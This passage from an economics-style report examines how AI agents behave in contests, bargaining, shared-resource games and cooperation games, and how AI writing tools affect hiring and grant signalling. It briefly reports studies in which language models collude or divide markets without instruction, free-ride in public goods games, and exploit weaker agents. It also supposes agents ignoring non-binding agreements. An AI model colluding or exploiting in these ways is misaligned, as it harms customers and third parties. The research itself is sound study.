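The natural choice is the two-player lottery contest for $100, since there is so much human data to compare with. The equilibrium bid of $25 may be too familiar, however. To distinguish a model that calculates from one that recalls the textbook answer, an experimenter could tell it what a fixed rival will bid:

| Rival's bid | Most profitable reply |
|---|---|
| $4 | $16 |
| $25 | $25 |
| $64 | $16 |

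A model that bids $25 every time is probably reciting a memorized answer. Changing the contest's decisiveness, r, would be another way to check for this. With r = 0.6, for example, the equilibrium bid is $15, which a model is less likely to have seen in training.

Each model's budget should be $100 rather than $50. Random bids average half the budget, so with $50 they would average $25 and look like equilibrium bids. The experimenter should also compare models told to maximise profit with models told to win, because principals may give either instruction.

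Each model would need more than one trial. If a model's bids had a standard deviation of $20, 100 independent bids would estimate its average to within about $4. That would easily distinguish the equilibrium bid from a bid of $43, which is the median overbidding in Sheremeta's survey applied to this prize.

If bids fall towards $25 as models improve and then level off, better reasoning removes overbidding but still leaves half of the prize wasted. If bids fall further, the models are jointly keeping them low, and the next step is to test whether this continues in a single round or against another developer's model. If bids rise, or the cost of reasoning grows faster than bids fall, greater capability adds to the waste even in this simple contest. The experiment would be cheap to run, since Shah and colleagues held more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o for less than $400.

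## Agents sharing scarce capacity and agents bargaining

Researchers have varied agents' sophistication in two situations related to contests. When agents share a resource that can serve only a few of them at once, more sophisticated agents often do worse as a group. In bargaining, more capable agents do better as a group, but the stronger side takes more of the gain. Bargaining is directly relevant to contests because rivals who can strike a deal don't need to fight.

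### Sharing a resource that can overload

In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents, each a small language model, share a resource that has room for one to six of them, like cars sharing a few charging points. In each round, every agent either requests access or holds back. If the requests fit within the capacity, each agent that requested access gains a point and each agent that held back loses one. If there are too many requests, the resource overloads and the scoring reverses.

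The models are tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and they do not reason about the game in words. Each model receives the number of agents that requested access in recent rounds and predicts the next number. A program converts this prediction into a probability that demand will fit within the capacity, which determines how likely the agent is to request access. Some agents tend to follow their model's prediction, while others tend to do the opposite.

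Johnson compared five populations, from the simplest to the most sophisticated:

- agents that request access at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents
- identical models that learn from experience how closely to follow their predictions
- different models that always follow their predictions
- different models that also learn from experience
- different models that learn and also form groups with agents that behave like them

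When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, the random agents overloaded it least often and the identical learners most often. When it had room for more, the two most sophisticated populations did best. With room for one agent, the group-forming population overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, while random requests would do so in 26 percent. With room for five, random requests would overload it in 36 percent of rounds, while the two most sophisticated populations almost never did.

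Overloads under scarcity come from swings in demand. Agents that learn from the same history tend to move together, and if all seven do so, demand jumps between zero and seven. The group-forming agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent acting alone, which limits the swings. Grouping therefore reduced overloads when capacity was scarce, but it increased them when capacity was plentiful. With 15 agents, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40 percent of them and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67 percent.

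The comparison is not quite fair to the sophisticated agents. The random agents were the simplest, but their request probability was based on the capacity and the number of agents, which the other agents did not know.

Agents that rarely overload a resource can also leave some of its capacity unused. The resource had room for five agents per round, but the group-forming agents made only three or four requests on average. Random agents would do worse than this if an overload shuts everyone out, with about 2.7 uses per round, but better if the resource can still serve five agents during an overload, with about 4.5.

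Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the group did badly. When the resource had room for one agent, the agents that followed their predictions won 84 percent of the time. But the resource was overloaded in nearly all of those rounds, so most of these wins were points for staying away from it, which would not help an owner who needed to charge a car.

Larger models may have the same problem. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) ran a similar game with three or four commercial models and told them both the capacity and the number of agents. Larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, compared with 53.8 percent for smaller ones. Random requests would overload it in 26 percent of rounds with three agents and room for one, and in 31 percent with four agents and room for two. Since these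 agents knew the capacity and the number of agents, a lack of this information cannot explain the overloading. The effect of size is less certain, because there were only 43 runs and the larger and smaller models did not always play under the same conditions.

### Why crowding is different from overinvestment

The loss in these games comes from crowding. Real devices use some battery power with each request, but the scoring ignores it, so the agents have nothing to overinvest. The dissipation rate would therefore be zero even if the resource overloaded in every round.

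Crowding is also easier to fix. Suppose there is room for two of the seven agents, and they take turns on a rota. An agent that goes out of turn causes an overload and loses a point, which is no better than waiting, so the agents only need a way to agree on a rota. In a lottery contest, each rival gains by breaking an agreement to spend less, so the rivals also need a way to enforce it.

Some shared resources have both problems. If agents draw on a stock that renews itself, such as fish in a lake, each can gain by taking more than is best for the group. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of language models failed to preserve the resource in GovSim, an earlier simulation of this kind. A rota would not be enough there, because an agent would profit by taking more than its share.

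### Bargaining with stronger agents

Bargainers can create value as well as divide it. If a buyer cares most about the delivery date and a seller about the price, a good negotiator on either side can find a deal that suits both. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in over 5,000 games with more than 30 models (*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*). The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or chose which public projects to fund. Joint gains rose with the models' LMArena ratings, and so did the amount that stronger agents took from weaker ones. Play turned from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models.

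The weaker side can therefore lose when the other side upgrades its agent, even though the deal's total value rises. If two equal agents split a deal worth $100, each principal gets $50. If a stronger agent raises the value to $110 but takes 60 percent of it, the other principal gets $44.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton thesis, reports that total gains fell as the agents' interests conflicted more. In a later paper with the same title, greater capability no longer brought steady improvement when the conflict was severe, and a larger reasoning budget did not reliably help. A contest for a single prize is close to the extreme case of conflict, so better bargaining may add little there unless the rivals can also trade something else, such as money.

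### The price of a better deal

Better deals can take longer. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had a buyer and a seller negotiate how much of a product to order and what to pay for it, when only the buyer knew how well the product would sell. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the results were as follows:

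| Model tier | Share of possible value | Average rounds | Negotiations ending in a loss for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |

In theory, rational agents would need only 1.25 rounds on average. The loss-making deals came almost entirely from two older models that do not reason before answering.

Whether the flagship models' better deals are worth the wait depends on what a round costs. Suppose that each extra round destroys a share d of the deal's value. The flagship tier loses its lead over the baseline tier when

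98.9 × (1 − d)^3.25 = 91.0 × (1 − d)^2.75.

Dividing one side by the other gives (1 − d)^0.5 = 0.92, so d is about 15 percent. The same calculation for the other pairs of tiers shows which one does best at each cost of delay:

| Value lost per round | Best tier |
|---|---|
| Less than 8% | Flagship |
| 8% to 27% | Mid-tier |
| More than 27% | Baseline |

These thresholds are approximate because they are calculated as if every negotiation took the average time. Liang and Xu's own figures support the same conclusion. Across settings where each side loses between 10 and 60 percent per round, the mid-tier models kept an average of 68 percent of the possible value, and the other two tiers kept about 65 percent.

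Such high costs are unlikely if agents exchange offers within seconds. If a deal loses 1 percent of its value per day, each round would have to take about eight days for the mid-tier models to overtake the flagships. Rounds could take that long in a firm whose managers approve every offer, but then the managers would be causing the delay.

Some of the delay comes from agents competing for a larger share. When OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it kept about 65 percent of the value. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini kept only 48 percent. GPT-5.2 also held out 0.43 rounds longer. If each round destroys 10 percent of the value, the extra delay destroys about 4 percent, a small loss for a much larger share. This kind of delay works like spending in a contest, because both sides lose value and the main effect is on how they divide the rest.

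When models from different developers negotiated, the stronger model did not always get the larger share. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, reached nearly the full possible value when it negotiated with itself. But when it sold to the other two companies' flagships, it kept only 27 percent on average, compared with 43 percent for GPT-5.2 and 48 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Three flagships are too few to overturn the trend that Zhang and colleagues found across more than 30 models, but they show that a firm can buy a highly capable agent and still get poor terms.

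### Paying a rival not to compete

If capable agents are good at finding deals, they could agree to skip the contest. In a lottery contest for $100, two equal rivals each spend $25 and gain $25 on average. If one instead pays the other between $25 and $75 to stay out, both are better off and neither spends anything on the contest.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people whose interests conflict can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if bargaining costs little enough. Often it costs too much. If lawyers charge $5,000 to arrange a settlement that saves the rivals half of the prize, settling is worthwhile only for prizes above $10,000. If agents can arrange the same settlement for $5, that threshold falls to $10.

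In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues explain why costs might fall this far. They start from Coase's 1937 work on the costs of using markets, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. AI agents could do much of this work very cheaply. They could also start negotiations earlier, hold many at once and continue them for longer, since their main limit is computing power rather than time.

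That patience could make settlements cheaper but also harder to reach. People often settle because they are tired of arguing, and an agent that can hold out indefinitely has less reason to give in. Shahidi and colleagues also suggest that if performance depends on computing power, the price of an agent could rise with the stakes, which would keep negotiations over large prizes expensive.

Even a cheap settlement may not reduce waste. If firms get $25 or more for staying out of a contest, other firms have a reason to threaten to enter it. The payment becomes another prize, like the jobs in Krueger's example that people wanted because of the bribes they could collect.

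A truce can also harm people outside it. Suppliers that agree not to bid against each other save effort, but their customer pays more, and such agreements are usually illegal. According to *Draining the Energy Commons*, earlier experiments found that language models can reach collusive outcomes or divide up markets without being told to. Society also loses any useful work, such as research, that the rivals would have done while competing.

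The rivals also have to keep their promises. A firm that accepts $40 to stay out could take the money and compete anyway.

### Do reasoning models keep to a truce?

Two studies from 2025 suggested that models that reason at length are worse at this kind of restraint. Both used a public goods game, in which players can pay into a shared fund that grows and is then divided equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping its own money.

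*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single-round games, while the reasoning model o1 contributed in only 20. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but each additional o1 agent lowered the group's total. A principal choosing an agent for a mixed group would therefore do better with o1, but if every principal chose o1, they would all do worse than if they had all chosen GPT-4o.

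In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds and could choose to join a group whose members rewarded and punished each other. Average contributions ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 of 20 tokens for ordinary models and from 5.4 to 12.6 for reasoning models. But raising o3-mini's reasoning setting from low to high increased its average contribution from 9.3 tokens to 12.6, so more reasoning did not always reduce contributions.

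The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models may have been temporary. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where cooperation benefits the group but costs the individual. In single-round games, the newer models almost never cooperated, whether or not they reasoned at length. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models, which could have passed on the tendency not to cooperate.

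In Affonso's data, a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Among models from the same developer, the more capable ones sometimes cooperated more. Anthropic's four most capable models cooperated about 70 percent of the time, and its two cheaper ones about 40 percent.

Li and Shirado's results also differ by developer. In the single-round public goods game, the reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in 2 of 100 games, while the ordinary version contributed in all 100. Reasoning had a smaller effect on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 93 games with reasoning and 99 without.

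A firm that wants a cooperative agent may not get one just by choosing the right developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that did not cooperate in *CoopEval*, possibly because of the tasks. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, and their basic games had one round, while Affonso's had several.

### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules to see what would make selfish agents cooperate. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0 percent means that nobody cooperates and 100 percent that everybody does:

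| Arrangement | Gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Single round, no help | 7% |
| New partners each round, with access to their records | 23–32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on what each player does | 80% |

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which proposal to use. A mediator might, for example, cooperate on the players' behalf only if all of them delegate to it. In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation if the players are sufficiently likely to meet again or have an enforceable agreement. The large differences in their results therefore come from how well the agents used them. Records of past behaviour worked worst, and more detailed records were less effective. This is a bad sign for firms that face different rivals in each contest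 and hope that a good reputation will restrain competition.

A contract can solve the upgrade game, in which a firm that buys the $15 agent alone earns $41.25 and leaves its rival with $6.25. Suppose the firms sign a contract under which a firm that upgrades alone must pay the other $20:

- If the rival does not upgrade, upgrading earns $21.25 and holding back earns $25.
- If the rival upgrades, upgrading earns $10 and holding back earns $26.25.

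Each firm now does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so together they save $30 in fees. They still spend $50 on the contest itself. To save that as well, they could agree to make no effort and toss a coin for the prize, which would earn each of them $50 on average. But a firm that secretly spent $1 would win the whole prize. To deter this, the penalty for making an effort would have to exceed $49, and someone would have to detect even $1 of spending. Buying an agent leaves an invoice, but it may be much harder to prove how much work the agent did on a particular bid.

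Selection for high earnings can also favour cooperation once contracts or similar mechanisms stop uncooperative agents from profiting at others' expense. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without such mechanisms, cooperation fell from an already low level to almost nothing. With contracts, mediators or repeated encounters with the same partners, the agents achieved at least 99 percent of the possible gain.

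Real contracts are harder to write than those in *CoopEval*, where the agents knew every possible outcome and its value, and enforcement was free and certain. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a somewhat more realistic task. Two agents must cross a board, often need each other's coloured chips to do so, and can promise to pay for each other's later moves. Some contracts are turned into code that makes the payments, while others stay in ordinary language and a separate model decides what they cover. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could make the agents cooperate better than ordinary trading did.

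### When agents invest too little

Capable agents that count only their own principal's profit may also invest too little. Suppose a supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one customer, which raises the machine's value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer can offer $1,000, and the supplier will accept because the machine is worth nothing to anyone else. A supplier that expects this will not adapt the machine. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

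Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, tested it with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They compared the agents with people in an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, who played the same game for euros. The table shows how often the seller invested:

| Terms | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
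| Sale at a fixed price of $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer another price | 67.2% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |

The last contract works because the buyer will pay $15,000 only for an adapted machine, so a seller that adapts earns $7,000. The seller loses this protection if the buyer can offer another price. People still invested more under a contract that allowed this, perhaps because a written price affected what both sides thought was fair. They gained an average of about $2,700 from adaptation under that contract, while the agents gained nothing. Under the strict contract, the agents gained $4,000, slightly more than the roughly $3,600 that people gained.

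The agents do not seem to be reciting a textbook answer. When Yao and colleagues changed the prices so that investing would reduce the seller's profit even under the strict contract, only one of the 185 sellers that reached the decision invested. Removing the instruction to maximise profit made almost no difference. But the human figures come from a separate experiment, and the agents could not talk to each other or build a relationship over several deals.

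A contract can even prevent an investment that would otherwise have happened. When sellers could name the price, all of them invested without a contract, because they could charge up to $22,000 for the adapted machine. None invested when a contract gave the buyer the option to buy at $15,000, because a seller could then make a profit of at most $7,000 by adapting the machine and could get nearly $10,000 for it as it was.

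The same attitude to promises could make contests more wasteful. People in laboratory contests often accepted the result of a coin flip that did not bind them. But agents that treat a losing flip as these buyers treated the renegotiable option will ignore it and compete, unless their principals have made the result binding.

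## Hiring, grants and other selection by submitted work

Choosing between two candidates by coin flip saves the effort of a contest, but it picks the better one only half the time. Employers, universities and research funders want to do better, so they ask candidates to submit work, such as a cover letter, a coding test or a grant proposal. They usually have little use for the work beyond what it reveals about the candidate.

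Submitting work to show ability is a form of what economists call *signalling*, an idea Michael Spence introduced in 1973. The work reveals ability only if able people can produce it more easily. Suppose an employer will pay $12 extra to a freelancer it believes to be skilled. A proposal that shows a real understanding of the job takes a skilled freelancer $5 worth of time and an unskilled one $15 worth. Only skilled freelancers gain by writing one, so the employer can treat it as evidence of skill. If an AI tool lets anyone write such a proposal for 50 cents, everyone does, and the proposals no longer show who is skilled.

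The signal fails because the tool closes the gap between the two costs, not simply because it lowers them. If the tool had cut both costs to a tenth, to 50 cents and $1.50, the employer could expect applicants to write ten times as much, and the costs would be $5 and $15 again.

### How much signalling wastes

Frankel and Kartik calculate in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* what share of their reward candidates use up when each one's work reveals exactly how able they are. Let b be the percentage by which the reward rises when a candidate seems 1 percent more able. Let s be the percentage by which the cost of the same work falls when a candidate really is 1 percent more able. The wasted share is

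b/(b + s).

The paper proves that this share is the same for everyone if b and s are. The formula then follows from considering a candidate who does a little more work to pass for someone 1 percent more able:

- The candidate's reward would rise by b percent.
- The more able person spends b percent more than the candidate, because both spend the same share of their rewards.
- The same work costs the more able person s percent less, so matching it would raise the candidate's own spending by b + s percent.

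In equilibrium, the gain from this small deception equals its cost. So b percent of the reward equals (b + s) percent of the spending, which means spending is b/(b + s) of the reward.

With b = s = 1, candidates waste half of the reward. Someone who earns $1,000 by seeming able spends $500 on proving it. If AI help halves s, the waste rises to two-thirds, or $667. Without AI help, a candidate who is twice as able as another can do the same work at half the cost. With it, the work costs the more able candidate 71 percent of what it costs the other, so they have to do more of it to deter less able candidates from imitating them.

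As in the lottery contest, making the task easier for everyone doesn't change the share of value that is wasted. Frankel and Kartik apply this to college admissions, where some reformers want shorter tests and others want harder ones. In their model, neither change reduces the wasted share, but a test that gave able students a larger advantage would.

Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, concludes that applicants to PhD programmes can end up worse off if AI makes all of them equally more productive while the number of places stays fixed. More applicants send strong signals, so each signal is worth less.

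### Many candidates for one job

When candidates compete for a single job, b depends on how many there are. Suppose their abilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. A candidate who is better than 80 percent of people beats one rival with a chance of 0.8 and nine rivals with a chance of 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent. With N candidates, b is N − 1. If s is 1, they waste (N − 1)/N of the job's value, the same share as in a lottery contest at a constant price per unit of effort:

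| Candidates | Share wasted if s = 1 | Share wasted if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 60 | 98% | 99% |

AI help that narrows the gap between candidates adds the most waste when few candidates compete, because competition among many already wastes nearly all the value at stake. Offering more jobs to the same candidates reduces the waste.

Competition of this kind was growing well before AI could write. Wang cites research on the five leading economics journals, where submissions nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s while the number of published articles fell. Acceptance rates dropped from about 15 percent to 6 percent, and the average paper nearly tripled in length. Some of the extra pages presumably improved the papers and so were not wasted, although the formula gives submitted work no value except as a signal.

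### Routine work and the threshold

*Performance Manipulation*, by Qiu, Yu and Xu, presents a model of why AI would help weaker candidates more. In the model, AI makes routine work more productive for everyone, while creative work still depends on expertise. Contestants divide their time between the two. The organiser wants creative work but can see only the overall result.

A simple version shows what happens as AI improves. Suppose a strong contestant has an ability of 2 and a weak one an ability of 1, and each works for three hours. Creative work for a hours adds ability × ln(1 + a) to the score, and routine work for r hours adds AI capability × ln(1 + r). Each contestant divides the three hours to get the highest score:

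| AI capability | Strong: routine hours | Weak: routine hours | Strong: score | Weak: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 3 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

Both scores rise, but the gap between them shrinks and then disappears. At a capability of 8, neither contestant does creative work, and the submissions no longer show who is stronger. Weaker contestants give up creative work first, so at one stage submissions still distinguish among the best contestants but not among the rest.

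Competition makes weaker contestants do more routine work than they otherwise would. Suppose AI capability is 4 and a prize leads both contestants to work three hours instead of two. The weak one spends the whole extra hour on routine work, while the strong one splits it into 40 minutes of routine work and 20 of creative work. Qiu and colleagues call the weak contestant's response *performance manipulation*, because it raises the score without providing what the organiser wants. In their model, though, some contestants of low to middling ability do creative work only because there is a prize.

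The level of AI capability at which submissions stop revealing people's ability can also change. It rises if people learn from AI and become more able, because AI must then be more capable before it crowds out their creative work. It falls if people let AI do their learning for them.

### A test on Kaggle

Qiu and colleagues collected nearly 1,500 scripts that contestants had shared from 28 contests on Kaggle, a platform that hosts contests in building prediction models. They had a language model count the creative and routine techniques in each script. A technique counted as routine if any data scientist would try it first on the same data without knowing anything about the contest.

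Experts used more creative techniques than other contestants, but the paper describes the gap both as "roughly twice as much" and as "roughly 50% more". The first description matches the overall averages of 1.87 creative techniques per script for experts and 0.85 for others, a ratio of 2.2. The second compares people in the same contest, where the gap is 0.41 techniques, or about 45 percent. The second is the better measure of what expertise adds, because the first also reflects which contests the experts' scripts came from. Within a contest, experts and others used about the same number of routine techniques.

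These results support the assumption that expertise matters more for creative work. They provide little evidence about the effects of AI, since the contests took place between 2010 and 2021, before ChatGPT. They also can't show that competition causes manipulation, because there was no comparison with people doing the same work without a prize. And Kaggle ranks people as experts partly by how popular their shared code is, so writing creative code may itself help someone earn the expert rank.

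Newer contests would test the model better. In the older ones, experts scored 3.6 points higher than others in the same contest, on a 100-point scale of predictive accuracy. If the model is right, that lead should have shrunk since AI tools became common.

### When signals stop working

Beyond the threshold, candidates gain nothing by working harder to prove their ability, so signalling waste can fall to zero. But employers then have almost no information about which candidates are more able. Whether this is better overall depends on how much that information was worth.

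Frankel and Kartik make this comparison for employers who invest more in workers they believe to be able, for example by giving them better equipment. In one version of their model, b is 2, so a worker's value rises with the square of ability. Suppose that abilities vary a lot, with a standard deviation 1.2 times the average, and that a worker is worth $100 on average when the employer knows nothing. The possible outcomes per worker are:

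| Situation | Value after signalling costs |
|---|---|
| Employers learn everyone's ability for free | $244 |
| Candidates signal, with s = 2 | $122 |
| Candidates signal, with s = 1 | $81 |
| Nobody signals | $100 |

If AI help lowers s from 2 to 1, signalling stops being worth its cost. If AI then improves until signals fail completely, the value recovers to $100, which is still $22 per worker less than before AI. The dissipation rate would not reflect this loss, because it would be zero with nobody signalling.

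### Applications written by AI

The best field evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs there between 2021 and 2024. Each application included a price and a short written proposal. A language model graded how well each proposal fitted the job.

Before ChatGPT, raising this grade by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, and if hired they were more likely to finish the job successfully. By mid-2024, the same improvement in the grade helped only as much as a price cut of about $15. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time, so good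 tailoring had become a sign of low effort.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looks more closely at the April 2023 launch of this tool. The tool most helped workers who had previously tailored their letters least. After the launch, the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent. Workers used the tool for only about 17 percent of letters, but the link also weakened for the rest because employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it. Workers who still wrote every letter themselves therefore benefited less from tailoring them.

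Employers turned to evidence that was harder to fake. Cui and colleagues found that the link between replies and a worker's reputation on the website grew 22 percent. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found that on Upwork, a similar website, workers' written profiles came to matter less and their prices more in the kinds of jobs most exposed to AI. Both changes hurt skilled newcomers, who have no reputation yet and may not be the cheapest.

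To estimate the total cost, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but with writing that cost nothing and gave employers no useful signal. Employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19 percent less often and workers from the least able fifth 14 percent more often, because able workers tended to charge more and employers chose mainly by price. Wages fell by 5 percent. Workers as a group lost 4 percent of their surplus, employers gained less than 1 percent, and total surplus fell by 1 percent.

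The loss from worse matching was slightly larger than the saving from effortless writing. The saving was small because the average proposal had taken only a minute and a half to write. Grant proposals can take weeks, so the time saved there could be worth more than what is lost when proposals stop working as signals.

The tool's launch did less damage than the simulation suggests. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages. But their data end five months after the launch, when most letters were still written without the tool, whereas the simulation removes the signal entirely.

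### More applications to read

In Galdin and Silbert's data from Freelancer.com, the average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. AI may not be the only cause of the increase, since the study did not isolate its effect on the number of applications. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers who receive about 60 applications within minutes. LinkedIn reported a 45 percent rise in applications in 2025, according to Cui and colleagues, and many observers think AI is a major cause.

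Easier writing did not reduce the total time applicants spent applying for each job. The average application took 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT and 1.08 minutes in 2024, but each job received more applications, so the total went from about 43 minutes per job to about 68. These totals are rough because the time and volume figures cover slightly different periods and the website could not time every application.

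Proposals also became longer. An employer who read every proposal for a job would have read about 2,600 words before ChatGPT and 6,900 afterwards. Employers coped by ignoring most of them. They seriously considered about 12 proposals per job before and 17 after, so the number left unread rose from about 17 to 46, and the time applicants spent on those was wasted, however good the proposals were.

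Charging for applications would discourage some of them. Freelancer.com already limits its members' bids. In 2023 free members got 6 a month, and a plan with 100 cost $8.95, or about 9 cents per bid. Unlike the time spent on a long form, a fee is not wasted, because someone else receives the money. But able applicants pay the same fee as everyone else, so it does not help employers recognise them.

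### Tests that are harder to automate

Qiu and colleagues recommend tests in which creative work counts for more, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar system or judging between uncertain options. They report that Google is piloting interviews in which candidates repair broken software with an AI assistant, and interviewers assess how well candidates direct the assistant and check its answers. In the signalling formula, a test like this raises s, but simply making a test longer does not.

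This remedy depends on AI being much less useful for creative work than for routine work. In the model, AI does not help with creative work at all, an assumption that becomes less realistic as AI improves. Organisers would have to keep redesigning their tests, possibly with each new generation of AI.

Watching applicants work may stay useful longer than any particular test. Wang suggests short oral examinations and checks on whether applicants can reproduce their results. Galdin and Silbert suggest hiring people for short trials to learn about their ability on the job. Both approaches take more of the employer's time per candidate, which is a problem with 63 candidates, so employers would still need a quick way to choose whom to assess.

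### Steeper prizes

Qiu and colleagues also recommend a larger gap between each rank's prize and the next, which makes everyone aim for a higher score. Routine work has diminishing returns, so at some point creative work becomes worthwhile.

That point can be a long way off. In the earlier example with an AI capability of 8, the strong contestant starts creative work only after three hours of routine work, and the weak one only after seven. If a larger prize made both work five hours instead of three, the organiser would get 24 minutes of creative work from the strong contestant and none from the weak one. The strong contestant would lead by 0.1 points out of more than 14, which luck could easily reverse.

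The case for steeper prizes also conflicts with the signalling results, where a steeper reward means a larger b and therefore more waste. The two papers address different goals. An organiser who will use the winning model may accept a lot of wasted effort to get a better one, but an employer who throws the tests away has no such reason to accept the waste.

The proof also covers fewer cases than the advice suggests. It compares two prize schemes only when every gap between prizes in one is at least as large as in the other. If the last-ranked contestant gets nothing in either scheme, larger gaps always mean a larger total budget. The proof therefore doesn't show whether an organiser with $10,000 should offer one prize or split the money between two.

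### Lotteries for grants

Research grant proposals take a long time to write. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) use a contest model to estimate that the effort researchers waste on proposals may be comparable to the total scientific value of the funded research. The University of Washington (2019) summarised their complaint as being that researchers now compete over who writes the best applications instead of who has the best ideas.

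One proposed reform is a partial lottery, in which reviewers select a pool of good proposals, such as the top 40 percent, and the funder draws the winners at random from that pool. *How to reform scientific grants?* (Marginal Revolution, 2019) reposts Bergstrom's explanation that applicants then have a lower bar to clear and gain less by clearing it, so they spend less time perfecting their proposals.

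The signalling tournament gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose ten researchers compete for a grant worth $100,000 to whoever gets it, with abilities spread evenly and s = 1:

| Rule | Total spent on proposals | Winner's average ability, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The best proposal wins | $90,000 | 91% |
| Lottery among the top four | $72,000 | 77% |
| Lottery among all ten | $0 | 50% |

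If the scientific value of the winner's project is proportional to ability, the lottery among the top four saves $18,000 but loses about 14 percent of the best possible project's value, so it is better than ranking only if that project is worth less than about $133,000. If the waste equals the scientific value of the funded work, as Gross and Bergstrom think possible, the best project in this example is worth $99,000 and the lottery is better. The lottery loses no scientific value if reviewers can't tell the top four apart, but if they can, ranking would be far better for a project that could lead to a major medicine.

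AI weakens the case for partial lotteries in one respect. A lottery gives everyone in the pool the same chance, so it attracts anyone who can qualify. If an AI-written proposal is good enough to qualify, researchers with poor ideas will apply too, and some will apply several times. A funder could limit each researcher to one application, but reviewers would still have to read every application. Drawing lots before the review would save them much of that reading. One German funder has tried this, and *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports lower estimated costs.

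Few large funders have adopted lotteries for awarding grants. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major funder to use a partial lottery, in 2013. By early 2025 the main public funders in the United States, Britain, France and Germany had explored the idea but not adopted it. One worry is that the public would trust the system less if it openly relied on chance.

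In an interview with NC State, Gross suggests giving more weight to researchers' past work, so that they compete by doing science instead of describing it. Their effort would then produce something useful even when they lose. But newcomers would have the same difficulty as newcomers on Freelancer.com, because they have no record to show. A funder could reduce this problem by judging established researchers on their past work and keeping a separate lottery for first-time applicants.

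## Financial trading and the race for speed

Computers have competed in financial markets for decades, while employers have received AI-written applications for only a few years. Exchanges record the time of every order, so economists can measure how much faster traders have become and whether the extra speed earned them more.

### How a latency race works

Futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago. SPY, a fund that holds the same companies' shares, trades in and around New York. Both depend on the value of the same shares, so when the futures price jumps, the fund's price has to follow.

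Most of the offers to buy and sell come from *market makers*, firms that stand ready to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn money from the gap between the two prices, called the *spread*. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares of the fund at $400.00 when a jump in Chicago makes them worth $400.05. The market maker sees the jump and tries to cancel its offer, but a trader who buys the shares first gains $50 at its expense. Economists call this kind of profit *latency arbitrage*, after *latency*, the traders' term for the delay between a signal and the response.

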